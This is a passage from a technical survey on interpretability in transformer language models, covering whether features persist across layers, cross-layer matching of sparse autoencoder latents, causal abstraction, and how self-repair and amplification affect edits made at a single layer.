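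Their examples also show that the inputs that activate an element can change considerably across layers while its direction stays fixed. At layer 0, element 30 activates on the word "left" in every sense, including a left hand and a political left wing. By layer 2 most of its strongest activations are on the verb, as in leaving a country, and by layer 4 all of them are. A classifier that used only this element's activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned for the task (96.3). Another element activates on brackets and numbers at layers 4 and 6, and on unit conversions, such as inches followed by centimetres, at layer 8. Each of these elements is one feature if features are defined by direction, but if they are defined by inputs, element 30 is at least two features, one for the word "left" and one for its meaning as a verb.

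Crosscoders instead match features across layers by the inputs that activate them, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. But a crosscoder latent has a single activation shared by all layers, so its design guarantees the match. The reconstruction loss scores each layer separately, and Demou and colleagues argue that it doesn't push a latent to represent the same feature at two layers.

Two representations have the same causal role if the same change to either has the same consequences. No two representations in different layers can strictly meet this definition, because one at layer 5 can affect layers 6 to 15 and one at layer 15 can't. A usable definition requires only that the same earlier information produces both representations and that changing either has the same effect on something downstream of both, such as the next word.

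The first two criteria can disagree when a feature's direction drifts across layers. Suppose a feature fires on the same texts at every layer, but its direction turns by 20 degrees per layer, always in the same plane. Directions in adjacent layers have a cosine similarity of 0.94, while directions four layers apart have a similarity of only 0.17. With a similarity threshold between these values, adjacent layers match but layers four apart don't. If A is the same feature as B and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C, but a similarity threshold can't guarantee that.

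Correlations between activations have this weakness too, because a correlation is a kind of cosine. Even if five successive correlations are each 0.95, the first and last latents can be uncorrelated. The panic latents that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small pass this stricter check, because the five links between layers 0 and 5 have correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.64 between the first and last latents.

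Suppose a feature in layer 5 detects that a request mentions a weapon, and a feature in layer 8 combines this with the rest of the wording to detect that the request is dangerous. If nearly every request in the dataset that mentions a weapon is dangerous, the two features fire together, and a crosscoder may give them one latent. On a question about medieval swords, only the layer 5 feature would fire. Matching features by the inputs that activate them therefore gives an answer that holds only for a particular dataset.

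| Case | Same direction | Same inputs | Same causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting feature | one feature between neighbours, several over a distance | one | one, if changes at either depth affect behaviour alike |
| Element 30 in BERT | one | at least two | untested |
| Two-step chain | usually two | one or two, depending on the texts | two |

### Localization, decomposition and causal abstraction

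Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in biology and psychology. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies scientists use to explain complex systems. Decomposition treats a system's activity as the product of several simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a particular component.

On this account, a researcher has to identify the operation that produces a feature before asking where the feature is. The task in the weapon example can be divided into two operations, detecting a weapon and judging the request, and each might happen in a single layer. The task would then span multiple layers even though each feature was produced in only one. To call a feature distributed, the researcher would have to show that several layers each do part of a single operation, such as detecting weapons.

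Some operations are much more localized than that. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder latents copying single MLP neurons are common in both typical activations and attribution graphs, and saw similar patterns in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

Both strategies work best on what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions within each part are stronger than interactions between parts. Bechtel and Richardson stress that scientists often assume a system is nearly decomposable before they have shown it. In a transformer, treating layers 5 and 6 as separate components may be a mistake if layer 6 depends heavily on what layer 5 has just written, even though layers seem like the natural parts because the architecture is drawn that way.

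Causal abstraction is a more formal account, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with a variable $V$, and pairs $V$ with a set $S$ of the network's activations. The test runs the network on one input, $x$, but gives the activations in $S$ the values they take on another input, $x'$. If the proposal is right, the output changes just as the algorithm's output would with $V$ set to its value on $x'$:

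$$N_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow V(x')}(x)$$

Here $N$ is the network's output and $A$ is the algorithm's. The equation should hold for every pair of inputs, though in practice researchers report how often it holds on a sample.

The set $S$ can include activations from many layers, so one variable can have many physical parts. The variable counts as distributed over depth only if swapping the whole set works and no swap at a single layer does. A feature that the residual stream merely relays doesn't qualify, even if it is visible in many layers, because one swap near its source would be enough.

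How many layers a feature spans also depends on which activations the researcher examines. If the MLPs in layers 5 and 6 build a feature jointly, a swap restricted to MLP outputs must include both layers. A single swap in the residual stream just after layer 6 can succeed, provided that nothing important has already used layer 5's contribution. The same feature then spans two layers of MLP outputs but can be swapped at one point in the residual stream, so some apparent disagreements about span may only reflect which activations were examined.

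An algorithm can pass a causal abstraction test even if it leaves out a step in the model's computation. For example, an algorithm with a single variable for "dangerous request" may pass, and so may a more detailed one that also has a variable for "weapon". A researcher would find the two steps only by proposing the more detailed algorithm and swapping the weapon variable alone.

### Counterparts in the next layer

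Several groups have avoided the problems with decoder norms by measuring persistence without training a joint latent with a separate decoder for each layer.

Like Yun and colleagues' dictionary, the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues has one direction per latent for all layers. Each latent has a separate activation at every layer, so it can be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 4. Lawson and colleagues trained these SAEs mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active at each layer and token.

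One way to measure how widely a latent spreads across layers is to treat its activations as a distribution over layers and compute the variance. A latent that is equally active at layers 3, 4 and 5 on one token has a variance of 2/3 on that token. A latent that is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength, has a variance of 0 on each token but 9 when the two tokens are pooled.

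Pooled over 10 million tokens, the average latent's variance in layer index was 54% to 88% of the variance over all latents together, and this share broadly grew with model size. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its pooled variance. For a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, these ratios would give a standard deviation of half a layer to two layers on any one token.

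Drift could produce such narrow bands even if features span many layers. When a feature's direction changes enough, the feature stops activating one fixed-direction latent and starts activating another. The limit of 32 active latents could also cut a band short, since a feature that is still present but relatively weak may not be among the 32. The linear maps that Lawson and colleagues used to align the layers made little difference, but a single map for each layer can correct only for changes that many features share, not for every feature's individual drift.

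When each layer has its own SAE, researchers can measure how often a latent has a counterpart in an adjacent layer. Balcells and colleagues found that over half of the latents in GPT-2 small appeared or disappeared at each layer, but this turnover is hard to interpret without a baseline. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed used to train an SAE left most latents without a proper counterpart, so a latent can lack one even when the model hasn't changed.

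Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next SAE had missed the feature. They took the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct and looked for the missing latent's direction there. They found no sign of it, and suggest that such features may have split or merged with others. But they searched for the old direction, so they could have missed a feature that had moved to a new one.

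Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between SAEs for Gemma 2 2B using only the SAEs' weights. They paired each latent with exactly one in the next layer, choosing the pairs that minimized the total squared difference between the two SAEs' weights. Before comparing the weights, they rescaled them by each latent's activation threshold, because the thresholds grow with depth, as does the size of the residual stream. They then used a language model to judge whether the written descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing, in about 1,600 comparisons along 100 paths through the layers.

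When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of matched descriptions declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. This is the most direct estimate of how long a typical feature persists, and it is far less than Gemma's 26 layers. The estimate is rough because the one-to-one rule assigns every latent a partner even if the feature has ended or split in two, which would make persistence look shorter. Vague descriptions could also make unrelated latents look alike.

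They also tried skipping a layer by translating its active latents into their partners and decoding those with the next layer's SAE. After the tenth layer, the model's predictions got only slightly worse when they did this. But the translation did no better than passing on the previous layer's reconstruction, so the result mostly reflects how little a single layer changes the residual stream.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev and colleagues looked for the source of each latent as well as its counterpart. For each latent in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, they found the latent with the closest decoder direction in each of three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the MLP's output and the attention block's output. If only the match in the previous residual stream was active, they inferred that the feature had been carried forward.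 If only the MLP match was active, the feature was probably new. If both of these matches were active, the MLP had probably processed an existing feature.

When they applied this to 250 samples from each of four datasets, the largest group was latents with no active match in any of the three places. They suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors may explain this. Layers 0 to 5 were hard to interpret, layers 6 to 15 were fairly stable, and from layer 16 a growing share of latents came from the previous stream alone. After layer 18, the MLPs introduced fewer new features.

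Later layers seem to preserve more features in Gemma, whereas in GPT-2 small turnover was highest in the later layers. The two studies also matched features differently, one by direction and the other by inputs, so either the model or the criterion could explain the discrepancy. Late in a network, the residual stream has a large norm and each layer changes its direction only slightly, which should favour matches by direction.

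To trace features across more layers, Laptev and colleagues linked the best match at each layer to the best match at the next. One path ends in a particle physics latent at layer 24. At layer 7, the latent on this path has a similarity of only 0.3 to the closest latent in the previous stream, but 0.82 to an MLP latent for datasets and measurements. Another path leads back from a layer-12 latent for London to earlier latents about fashion. Following the closest match always produces a path, even though the latents along it may not all represent the same feature.

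Persistence also seems to depend on the kind of feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the similarity of directions at the first two layers with that of random pairs of vectors. The similarity was 10.7 standard deviations above chance for latents that respond to a single token, and 4.0 for latents that respond to a mixture of things. A token's identity never changes, so rewriting it would serve little purpose. In image models, *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) reports that features from early layers stay active across many layers, as Yun and colleagues had claimed for BERT. The average feature also spanned more layers as training went on.

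These methods tend to find runs of a few layers, though some are much longer. They probably underestimate the length of the longest runs, since a failed match ends a run even if the feature continues.

### Breaking the hand-off

Researchers can, at least in principle, use an intervention to find out whether two layers build a feature jointly or one depends on the other, which matching latents can't show. They remove the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input, leave it available to every other component, and check whether the behaviour persists.

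Let $f_5$ and $f_6$ be everything that layers 5 and 6 add to the stream. In a normal run, the stream after layer 6 is

$$h_6 = h_4 + f_5(h_4) + f_6\big(h_4 + f_5(h_4)\big)$$

With the hand-off broken, it is

$$h_6' = h_4 + f_5(h_4) + f_6(h_4)$$

Layer 5's output is still in the stream for layer 7 and all later layers. Only layer 6 has to do without it.

Suppose layer 5 normally writes 2 units of a feature and layer 6 writes 3, and layer 6 is then prevented from reading layer 5's output. If the layers build the feature jointly, layer 6 still writes its 3 units, the total is still 5, and behaviour that depends on the feature should persist. If the layers form a two-step chain, layer 6 lacks an input it needs and can't compute its own feature. The Boolean toy model behaves this way, since its second MLP writes nothing when it can't read the first MLP's output.

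Amplification would also fail the test. If layer 6 writes 1.5 units for every unit it reads from layer 5, breaking the hand-off leaves only layer 5's 2 units instead of 5. A failure shows that the later layer depends on the earlier one, but a researcher still has to check what the later layer has stopped writing. If it was more of the same feature, the layers were amplifying it, and if it was a different feature, they formed a chain. A new direction is only weak evidence of a chain, because MLPs seem to relay many features in a new direction. Inputs where only one of the two candidate features is present, like the question about medieval swords, would be more convincing.

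The behaviour could survive for several reasons even if the layers don't build the feature jointly. Layer 6 may not contribute to the behaviour at all, which the researcher can check by deleting all of its output. Layer 7 may also carry out the missing step, since it can still read layer 5's output. To rule this out, the researcher would have to stop every later layer that could carry out the step from reading that output.

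A behaviour can also fail for reasons unrelated to the feature. Subtracting a large vector gives layer 6 an input unlike any it received in training, and layer normalisation then rescales whatever remains. Replacing layer 5's output with its output on another prompt disturbs the model less than deleting it. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would show how much damage comes from the disturbance rather than from losing the feature.

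Researchers have kept some layers of real language models from receiving the preceding layer's output, mostly to make the models run faster. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) ran consecutive layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, so that each received the same input and none received the others' outputs. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The intact model's perplexity was 6.2.

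Calvo González and colleagues paired up layers 4 to 29 so that the second layer in each pair couldn't use the first one's output, and perplexity rose to 9.1. It rose to 9.3 when they ran layers 17 to 27 all in parallel, and to 9.1 when they shuffled layers 15 to 25 into random orders. Removing layers did more damage than running them in parallel, so many middle layers contribute something that doesn't depend on their immediate neighbours. The researchers take this to mean that several layers work at the same level of abstraction.

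Perplexity still rises by nearly half, so some hand-offs evidently matter. Pairing also leaves most hand-offs in place, because each pair still reads everything that earlier pairs wrote. Since perplexity averages over all tokens, a chain that is necessary for only one token in a thousand could fail completely without visibly changing it.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reorders and parallelises the middle layers of pretrained Llama and BERT models, and compares them to painters who could all work on one canvas at once. *FFN Fusion* (2025) measures how much dropping one block changes the output of each later block, and uses the results to choose which runs of MLPs to merge into a single wider one. Lindsey and colleagues had the same arrangement in mind when they described cross-layer superposition, but in *FFN Fusion* the researchers build the wide layer themselves.

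*CQIL* (2024) gives a reason to be careful with all of these results. It feeds layers of LLaMA models the inputs of earlier layers to find out which layers can run at the same time. The inputs of neighbouring layers are more alike at greater depth and in larger models, because each layer adds a smaller part of a growing total. Withholding a late layer's output from the next layer in a large model therefore changes the next layer's input only slightly. The next layer may work almost as before even if it depends heavily on one small part of that input.

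Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied individual pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed, recording the largest change on any token to avoid missing rare computations. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers wrote, but the second-half layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones for the final prediction. Most layers in the second half therefore seem to refine the same prediction independently.

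Csordás and colleagues also subtracted one layer's contribution from a later layer's input without passing the change on to any other layer, which isolates the first layer's direct effect on the second. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, strong direct effects were sparse and weren't always between nearby layers. So breaking the link between neighbouring layers, as most of the other studies did, can miss the connections that matter most. But they measured only how the later layer's output changed, and didn't test whether the model still solved the problem.

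Long chains of features may be less common than the depth of these models would allow. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the models used more of their layers on questions that need several facts in sequence or on harder mathematics problems. They also found that later steps of a calculation did not take place in later layers. But this is evidence about how models divide up whole tasks, and a chain of two features could easily fit within the first half of the network.

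Evidence about individual features is thinner. Laptev and colleagues deleted matched latents at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma and recorded whether the target latent switched off. When both the previous stream and the MLP contained a match, deleting the one in the stream was about as likely to switch off the MLP's latent as the target. When the MLP's latent switched off, the MLP had been responding to the feature in the stream, as amplification predicts. But most targets switched off only after every matching latent was deleted, so the MLP or attention block often supplied enough of the feature by itself to keep the target on.

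Droste and colleagues did something similar in Pythia-160M when they deleted a latent from the incoming stream and observed the effect on the next MLP's latents. Neither group isolated what one layer had written, and both measured the effect only on other latents. A full test would remove one layer's contribution to one feature from a chosen later layer's input, leave it in place for every other layer, and measure the effect on the model's behavior. Nobody appears to have run this test on a real language model.

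## What an edit at one layer leaves in place

If a feature spans many layers, it may seem to follow that an edit at one of them is partial. The argument has three premises:

1. Several layers write the variable into the residual stream.
2. An edit at one layer acts directly on only some of those writes.
3. The remaining writes still influence behaviour.

If all three are true, the edit leaves some of the variable's influence in place.

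Evidence that several MLPs write the same feature supports the first premise, and the second holds unless the edit comes after every write. The third premise is weaker, because an edit to the residual stream also changes everything the model later computes from it. For example, layer 14 computes its write from the stream it receives, so if an edit at layer 10 removes what that computation needs, layer 14's write disappears too.

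*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for erasing all linearly readable information about a concept. To erase the concept from every layer, the method fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, and then fits the next layer's eraser to the edited activations. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model and then applying them together may leave some of this information behind, because each edit changes the activations at every later layer.

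A variable's influence can survive an edit to the residual stream in two ways. An earlier layer may already have used the variable, or a later layer may recompute it from information the edit didn't remove. Finding that a feature spans many layers doesn't establish that either has happened.

### Three writes and two readers

Suppose layers 5, 10 and 14 write a variable along the same direction, with strengths 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and layers 8 and 16 read it. Without an edit, layer 8 reads 1.0 and layer 16 reads 2.0.

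The effect of an edit depends on how layers 10 and 14 compute what they write. They might use the variable's value in the stream, in which case layer 10 writes 0.6 for every unit it reads and layer 14 writes 0.25 (0.4 divided by 1.6). Or they might rebuild the variable from other information and write 0.6 and 0.4 regardless of what the stream contains along this direction.

| Edit | Layer 8 reads | Layer 16 reads, if later writes follow the variable | Layer 16 reads, if later layers rebuild it |
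|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Erase the variable just after layer 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Erase it just after layer 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Remove only layer 10's write | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.4 |

Erasing the variable just after layer 10 removes the 1.6 units written so far. Layer 14 then writes either nothing or 0.4. In both cases, layer 8 has already acted on the full 1.0, and whatever it wrote in response is still in the stream along another direction.

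Removing only layer 10's write leaves part of the variable in place in both columns, because layer 5's contribution stays in the stream and layer 14 adds either 0.25 or 0.4 to it. Erasing the variable from the stream after layer 5 leaves part of it in place only if later layers rebuild it.

When later layers rebuild the variable, a researcher needs two erasures to remove it for both readers. If the researcher erases it after layer 5 and again after layer 14, layers 8 and 16 both read 0. The number of erasures needed therefore depends on where the readers are, and a variable with twenty writers and one reader needs only one well-placed erasure. In a real model, the readers are hard to find because any later block could be one.

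The two columns are extremes. In general, let $s_k$ be the variable's strength after layer $k$, and suppose that layer $k$ writes $r_k + g_k s_{k-1}$. The term $r_k$ comes from other information, and the gain $g_k$ determines how much the layer writes per unit of the variable it reads. If a researcher erases the variable just after layer $\ell$, its strength after layer $L$ is

$$s_L = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} r_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{L} (1 + g_j)$$

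After a variable is erased at one layer, the only part of it that remains in the final output is what later layers write from other information, though layers after those can amplify it. For example, suppose the variable is erased after layer 5. If layer 10 rebuilds it at a strength of 0.6 and layer 14 multiplies that by 1.25, the final strength is 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75.

Amplification corresponds to $r_k = 0$ and joint computation to $g_k = 0$. The evidence so far favours amplification as the reason many features extend over depth, and amplification is also when one early erasure works best. Long spans therefore support the partiality argument less than they first appear to. However, when Laptev and colleagues deleted matched latents in Gemma, most target latents stayed active until every match had been deleted, which suggests that $r_k$ is often not zero.

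The other information might come from a different token position, through attention, or from something layer 8 wrote. Suppose layer 10's output depends on the variable, but layer 14 rebuilds the variable from layer 8's output. Erasing the variable just after layer 5 then leaves nothing at layer 16, because layer 8 had no variable to read. Erasing it just after layer 10 leaves 0.4. The earlier edit removes more in this case, even though more of the layers that write the variable come after it.

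The example also assumes that the variable keeps one direction. If layer 5 writes at 40 degrees to the direction the edit removes, the edit leaves a component about 0.64 times as long as the original write, which a later layer might use. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports experiments with steering vectors trained for individual layers. The vectors improved performance by similar amounts, but the shift from an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. Checking a late layer for one expected direction can therefore miss an influence that reaches the output another way.

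### When later computation uses the edited value

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe a single edit that changed what a model computed next. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the layer-12 representation at a token recording part of the current state to that of a different state, without changing the visible text. On two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank.

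This is a favourable case for a single edit, because the fine-tuning trained the model to write out the state and continue from it. Shih and colleagues got a very different result with ordinary prompts containing ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They shuffled the examples' answers, then replaced the last token's activation with the one from a prompt with correctly matched answers. Replacing it at one early layer gave less than 2% of the improvement they got from replacing it at that layer and all later ones.

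One likely reason is that later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples, which the edit left in place. But the comparison doesn't show how many layers the model needs. Replacing the last token's activation through the final layer directly determines the output, so the repeated edit would succeed no matter how the model normally did the task.

### One layer's share of an attribution edge

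An edge in an attribution graph adds up what a CLT latent writes at several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues warn that intervening at a single layer "would only target a subset of a given edge". This seems to support the partiality argument.

In the example, a CLT might represent the variable with one layer-5 latent that has an activation of 1 and decoder norms of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. If a layer-16 latent has an encoder vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as these decoder vectors, the edge between the two latents has a weight of 2.0, ignoring attention and normalisation. Editing what the layer-5 latent writes at layer 5 changes only 1.0 of this weight, so the edit appears to leave half of the edge in place.

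The effect of removing the write at layer 5 depends on layers 10 and 14. If those layers write in proportion to what they read, their writes disappear too, and layer 16 reads 0. The effect calculated from the edge is correct only if the later layers rebuild the variable. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes both cases in the same way.

The warning also applies only to what a latent writes at one layer. Erasing the direction from the residual stream just after layer 10 removes 1.6 of the 2.0 even before any change in layer 14's output, so the warning doesn't show that an edit to the stream is partial.

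### Counting an effect twice

Editing every layer that a latent writes to can cause the opposite error. A researcher might add the latent's decoder vector for each layer to the residual stream as the model runs, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this risks counting the latent's effect twice, because what the model writes at one layer may already be a consequence of what it wrote at an earlier one.

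Suppose what later layers write depends on the variable's current value, and a researcher wants to add the variable to a prompt that lacks it. The researcher adds 1.0 after layer 5. Layer 10 reads this and writes 0.6, and the researcher adds another 0.6, bringing the total to 2.2. Layer 14 then writes 0.55, the researcher adds 0.4, and layer 16 reads 3.15. Adding only the 1.0 after layer 5 would have given the intended 2.0.

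This can distort comparisons between single-layer and multi-layer edits. In the example, the single-layer edit restored the variable to its normal strength, while the multi-layer edit overshot. The single-layer edit therefore had only 63% of the multi-layer edit's effect, which could be misread as a sign that it missed a third of the variable.

Subtraction has the same problem. On a prompt that contains the variable, subtracting 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 at the three layers leaves a reading of −1.15 at layer 16. But if the later layers rebuild the variable, subtracting all three writes gives exactly 0. The same multi-layer edit can be correct for one model and excessive for another, even if their decoder norms look identical. Erasing the variable by projection avoids over-subtraction, because removing a direction that is already absent has no effect.

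*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process both images and text read bar charts, replaces activations in windows of two or four neighbouring layers, because an edit at one layer may underestimate how long a representation remains recoverable. The study doesn't treat a larger effect from a wider window as evidence that every layer in that window performs the same operation. The joint effect isn't the sum or average of the single-layer effects, so it can't be divided among the layers.

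### Constrained and iterative patching

To avoid counting an effect twice, Ameisen and colleagues use what they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take each MLP's output from the unedited run, and change it by the amount the latent should add or remove at that layer. They hold the MLPs to these values and let the model run normally from the end of the range. Because no MLP inside the range recomputes its output, layer 10 can't respond to a change at layer 5 and amplify it a second time.

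If a researcher uses constrained patching over layers 5 to 14 to add the example variable, the value read at layer 16 is exactly 2.0. We learn almost nothing about the model from this result, because the researcher set all three writes in advance. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are almost guaranteed to confirm the direct edges in a graph, and certain to do so if the patched range ends where the target latent reads.

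A shorter range is more informative. If the range ends at layer 10, the researcher sets 1.6 and leaves layer 14 free. Layer 16 then reads 2.0 if layer 14 follows the variable and 1.6 if it doesn't. Constrained patching can therefore test what happens after the range, including whether one latent activates a second, which then activates a third. Inside the range it overwrites such effects, so layer 8, for instance, keeps its output from the unedited run even though the stream it reads has changed.

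Ameisen and colleagues used this property to find the layers at which a latent has its effect. In their acronym example, the latents for "Analytics" act mostly through other latents at layer 13 and above. The researchers expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" latents over a range of layers to level off before the range reached layer 13, then shrink as the range extended over the layers where the other latents respond.

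For most of their acronym experiments, they chose the end of the range that suppressed the answer most. This is a reasonable way to check the direction of an effect, but the result is a poor estimate of how much an edit at an arbitrary layer would achieve.

Iterative patching lets the latents inside the range respond. After changing one latent, the researcher uses the CLT to recompute the latents that read from the changed stream, adds up what they write, and moves on to the next layer. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting stream back into the real model. This captures downstream effects that constrained patching suppresses, such as a latent at layer 8 switching off. But errors can cascade through the repeated encoding and decoding, and Ameisen and colleagues consider the method less suitable for testing a particular edge.

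The knock-on effects inside the range are also computed by the replacement model. Suppose layer 5 writes the variable and layers 10 and 14 rebuild it, but the CLT assigns all three writes to its layer-5 latent. Switching that latent off with iterative patching makes layer 16 read 0. But if the variable were erased from the real model's stream after layer 5, layers 10 and 14 would rebuild it and layer 16 would read 1.0. A researcher therefore has to run the real layers after a safety edit to find out what the edit leaves in place.

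The real model's attention must also be able to change. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues fixed attention patterns at their values from the unedited run. This makes the results easier to compare with the graph, but it prevents attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) from compensating by attending to different tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that setting latents to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's prediction, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their edits captured the mechanisms only partly. When they reversed the activation of one group, which contained a single latent, the acronym changed only slightly, but at five times that strength the effect was clear. Later layers could also counteract small edits, making large ones necessary.

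### Self-repair

In self-repair, later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention block at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later block contributed to the model's original answer in logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities.

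After some of these replacements, a later attention block contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the response was strongest. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of a change, measured with all other components held at their original outputs, from its total effect, measured with the rest of the model allowed to change. This compensation, called self-repair, makes the total effect smaller than the direct effect.

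An edit can have a small total effect because of either erasure or a backup. McGrath and colleagues illustrate both with a model whose output is $x + f$, where $x$ normally equals some input $u$. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always 0. With a backup, $f$ is 0 when $x$ equals $u$ and becomes $u$ when it doesn't, so the output is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero changes nothing in either case, but with erasure $x$ had no net influence in the first place. Only the backup makes the edit partial in the sense that matters for safety, because something else now produces the behaviour.

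*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes an intermediate case in which one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This counts as $0.7x$ of self-repair, even though the edit has removed the component's entire net contribution.

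"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" removed individual attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that many later layers compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes restoring more than the edit had removed. In the final MLP, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, typically because they had been counteracting the head and did so less once it was removed.

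Normalisation also contributed, without any block changing its output. Removing a vector tends to shorten the residual stream, and layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the edit, and no later block responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

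where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

These experiments removed the output of one block or head and left the rest of the stream alone, so they correspond to removing one write in the example. The 70% figure doesn't necessarily apply to an edit that erases a direction from everything written so far. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in the answer's logit and left open whether later blocks also replace missing features.

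### Correction by the next layer

Compensation may begin in the next layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern developed during pretraining and was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

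Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up or down in the input to the next layer. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it, and the relationship between scale and opposition was close to linear. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, particularly early in the model. However, removing a contribution takes the model outside the conditions it was trained in, and they caution that this reversal could have a separate cause.

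Patrawala and colleagues also examined how a layer responds to small changes along particular directions. Where correction was present, the gains for the strongest parts of the previous layer's contribution clustered around −1 and 0.5. At a gain of −1, the next layer cancels anything an edit adds along that direction, while at 0.5 it increases an added 1.0 to 1.5. They suggest that correction may help explain why steering often requires very large additions. However, they didn't match these directions to named features, so the gain for a given safety-relevant variable could be positive or negative.

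*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tracks an added signal across more layers, in language models that generate text by gradually removing noise. Probes trained on the activations could measure how far this process had advanced. When the researchers steered this variable at layer 6, the probes' readings drifted back and, by the final blocks, nearly matched those from an unedited run. Steering towards extreme values left a lasting difference. The later layers may have rebuilt the variable from other information, since they could presumably estimate the model's progress again from the partly finished text.

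### Standing opposition or dormant backups

It is unclear whether self-repair requires any component to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation comes from connections that are already active in the intact model. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later components:

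$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it is fully reversed. They call a later component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. As the signal weakens, the counterweight's opposition to the verdict shrinks in proportion, and it may eventually support the verdict. This has the same form as the worked example, with one part that comes from elsewhere and one that depends on the edited variable.

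Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, selected because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. These proportions may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted to the responses at three edit strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The response levelled off when the edit went beyond a full reversal.

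*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes repair as dormant backups taking over. It uses a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something in a sentence. Three attention heads normally copy the right name, and eight others are known backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

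Removing a signal completely doesn't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues' graded edits have an advantage here because the two kinds of response differ when an edit is weak. If the response is linear, removing half of the signal produces half of the compensation, whereas a backup with a threshold might not respond until the edit is nearly complete. On the same task, seven of the ten heads that the graded edits could affect followed the linear pattern, all of them as counterweights.

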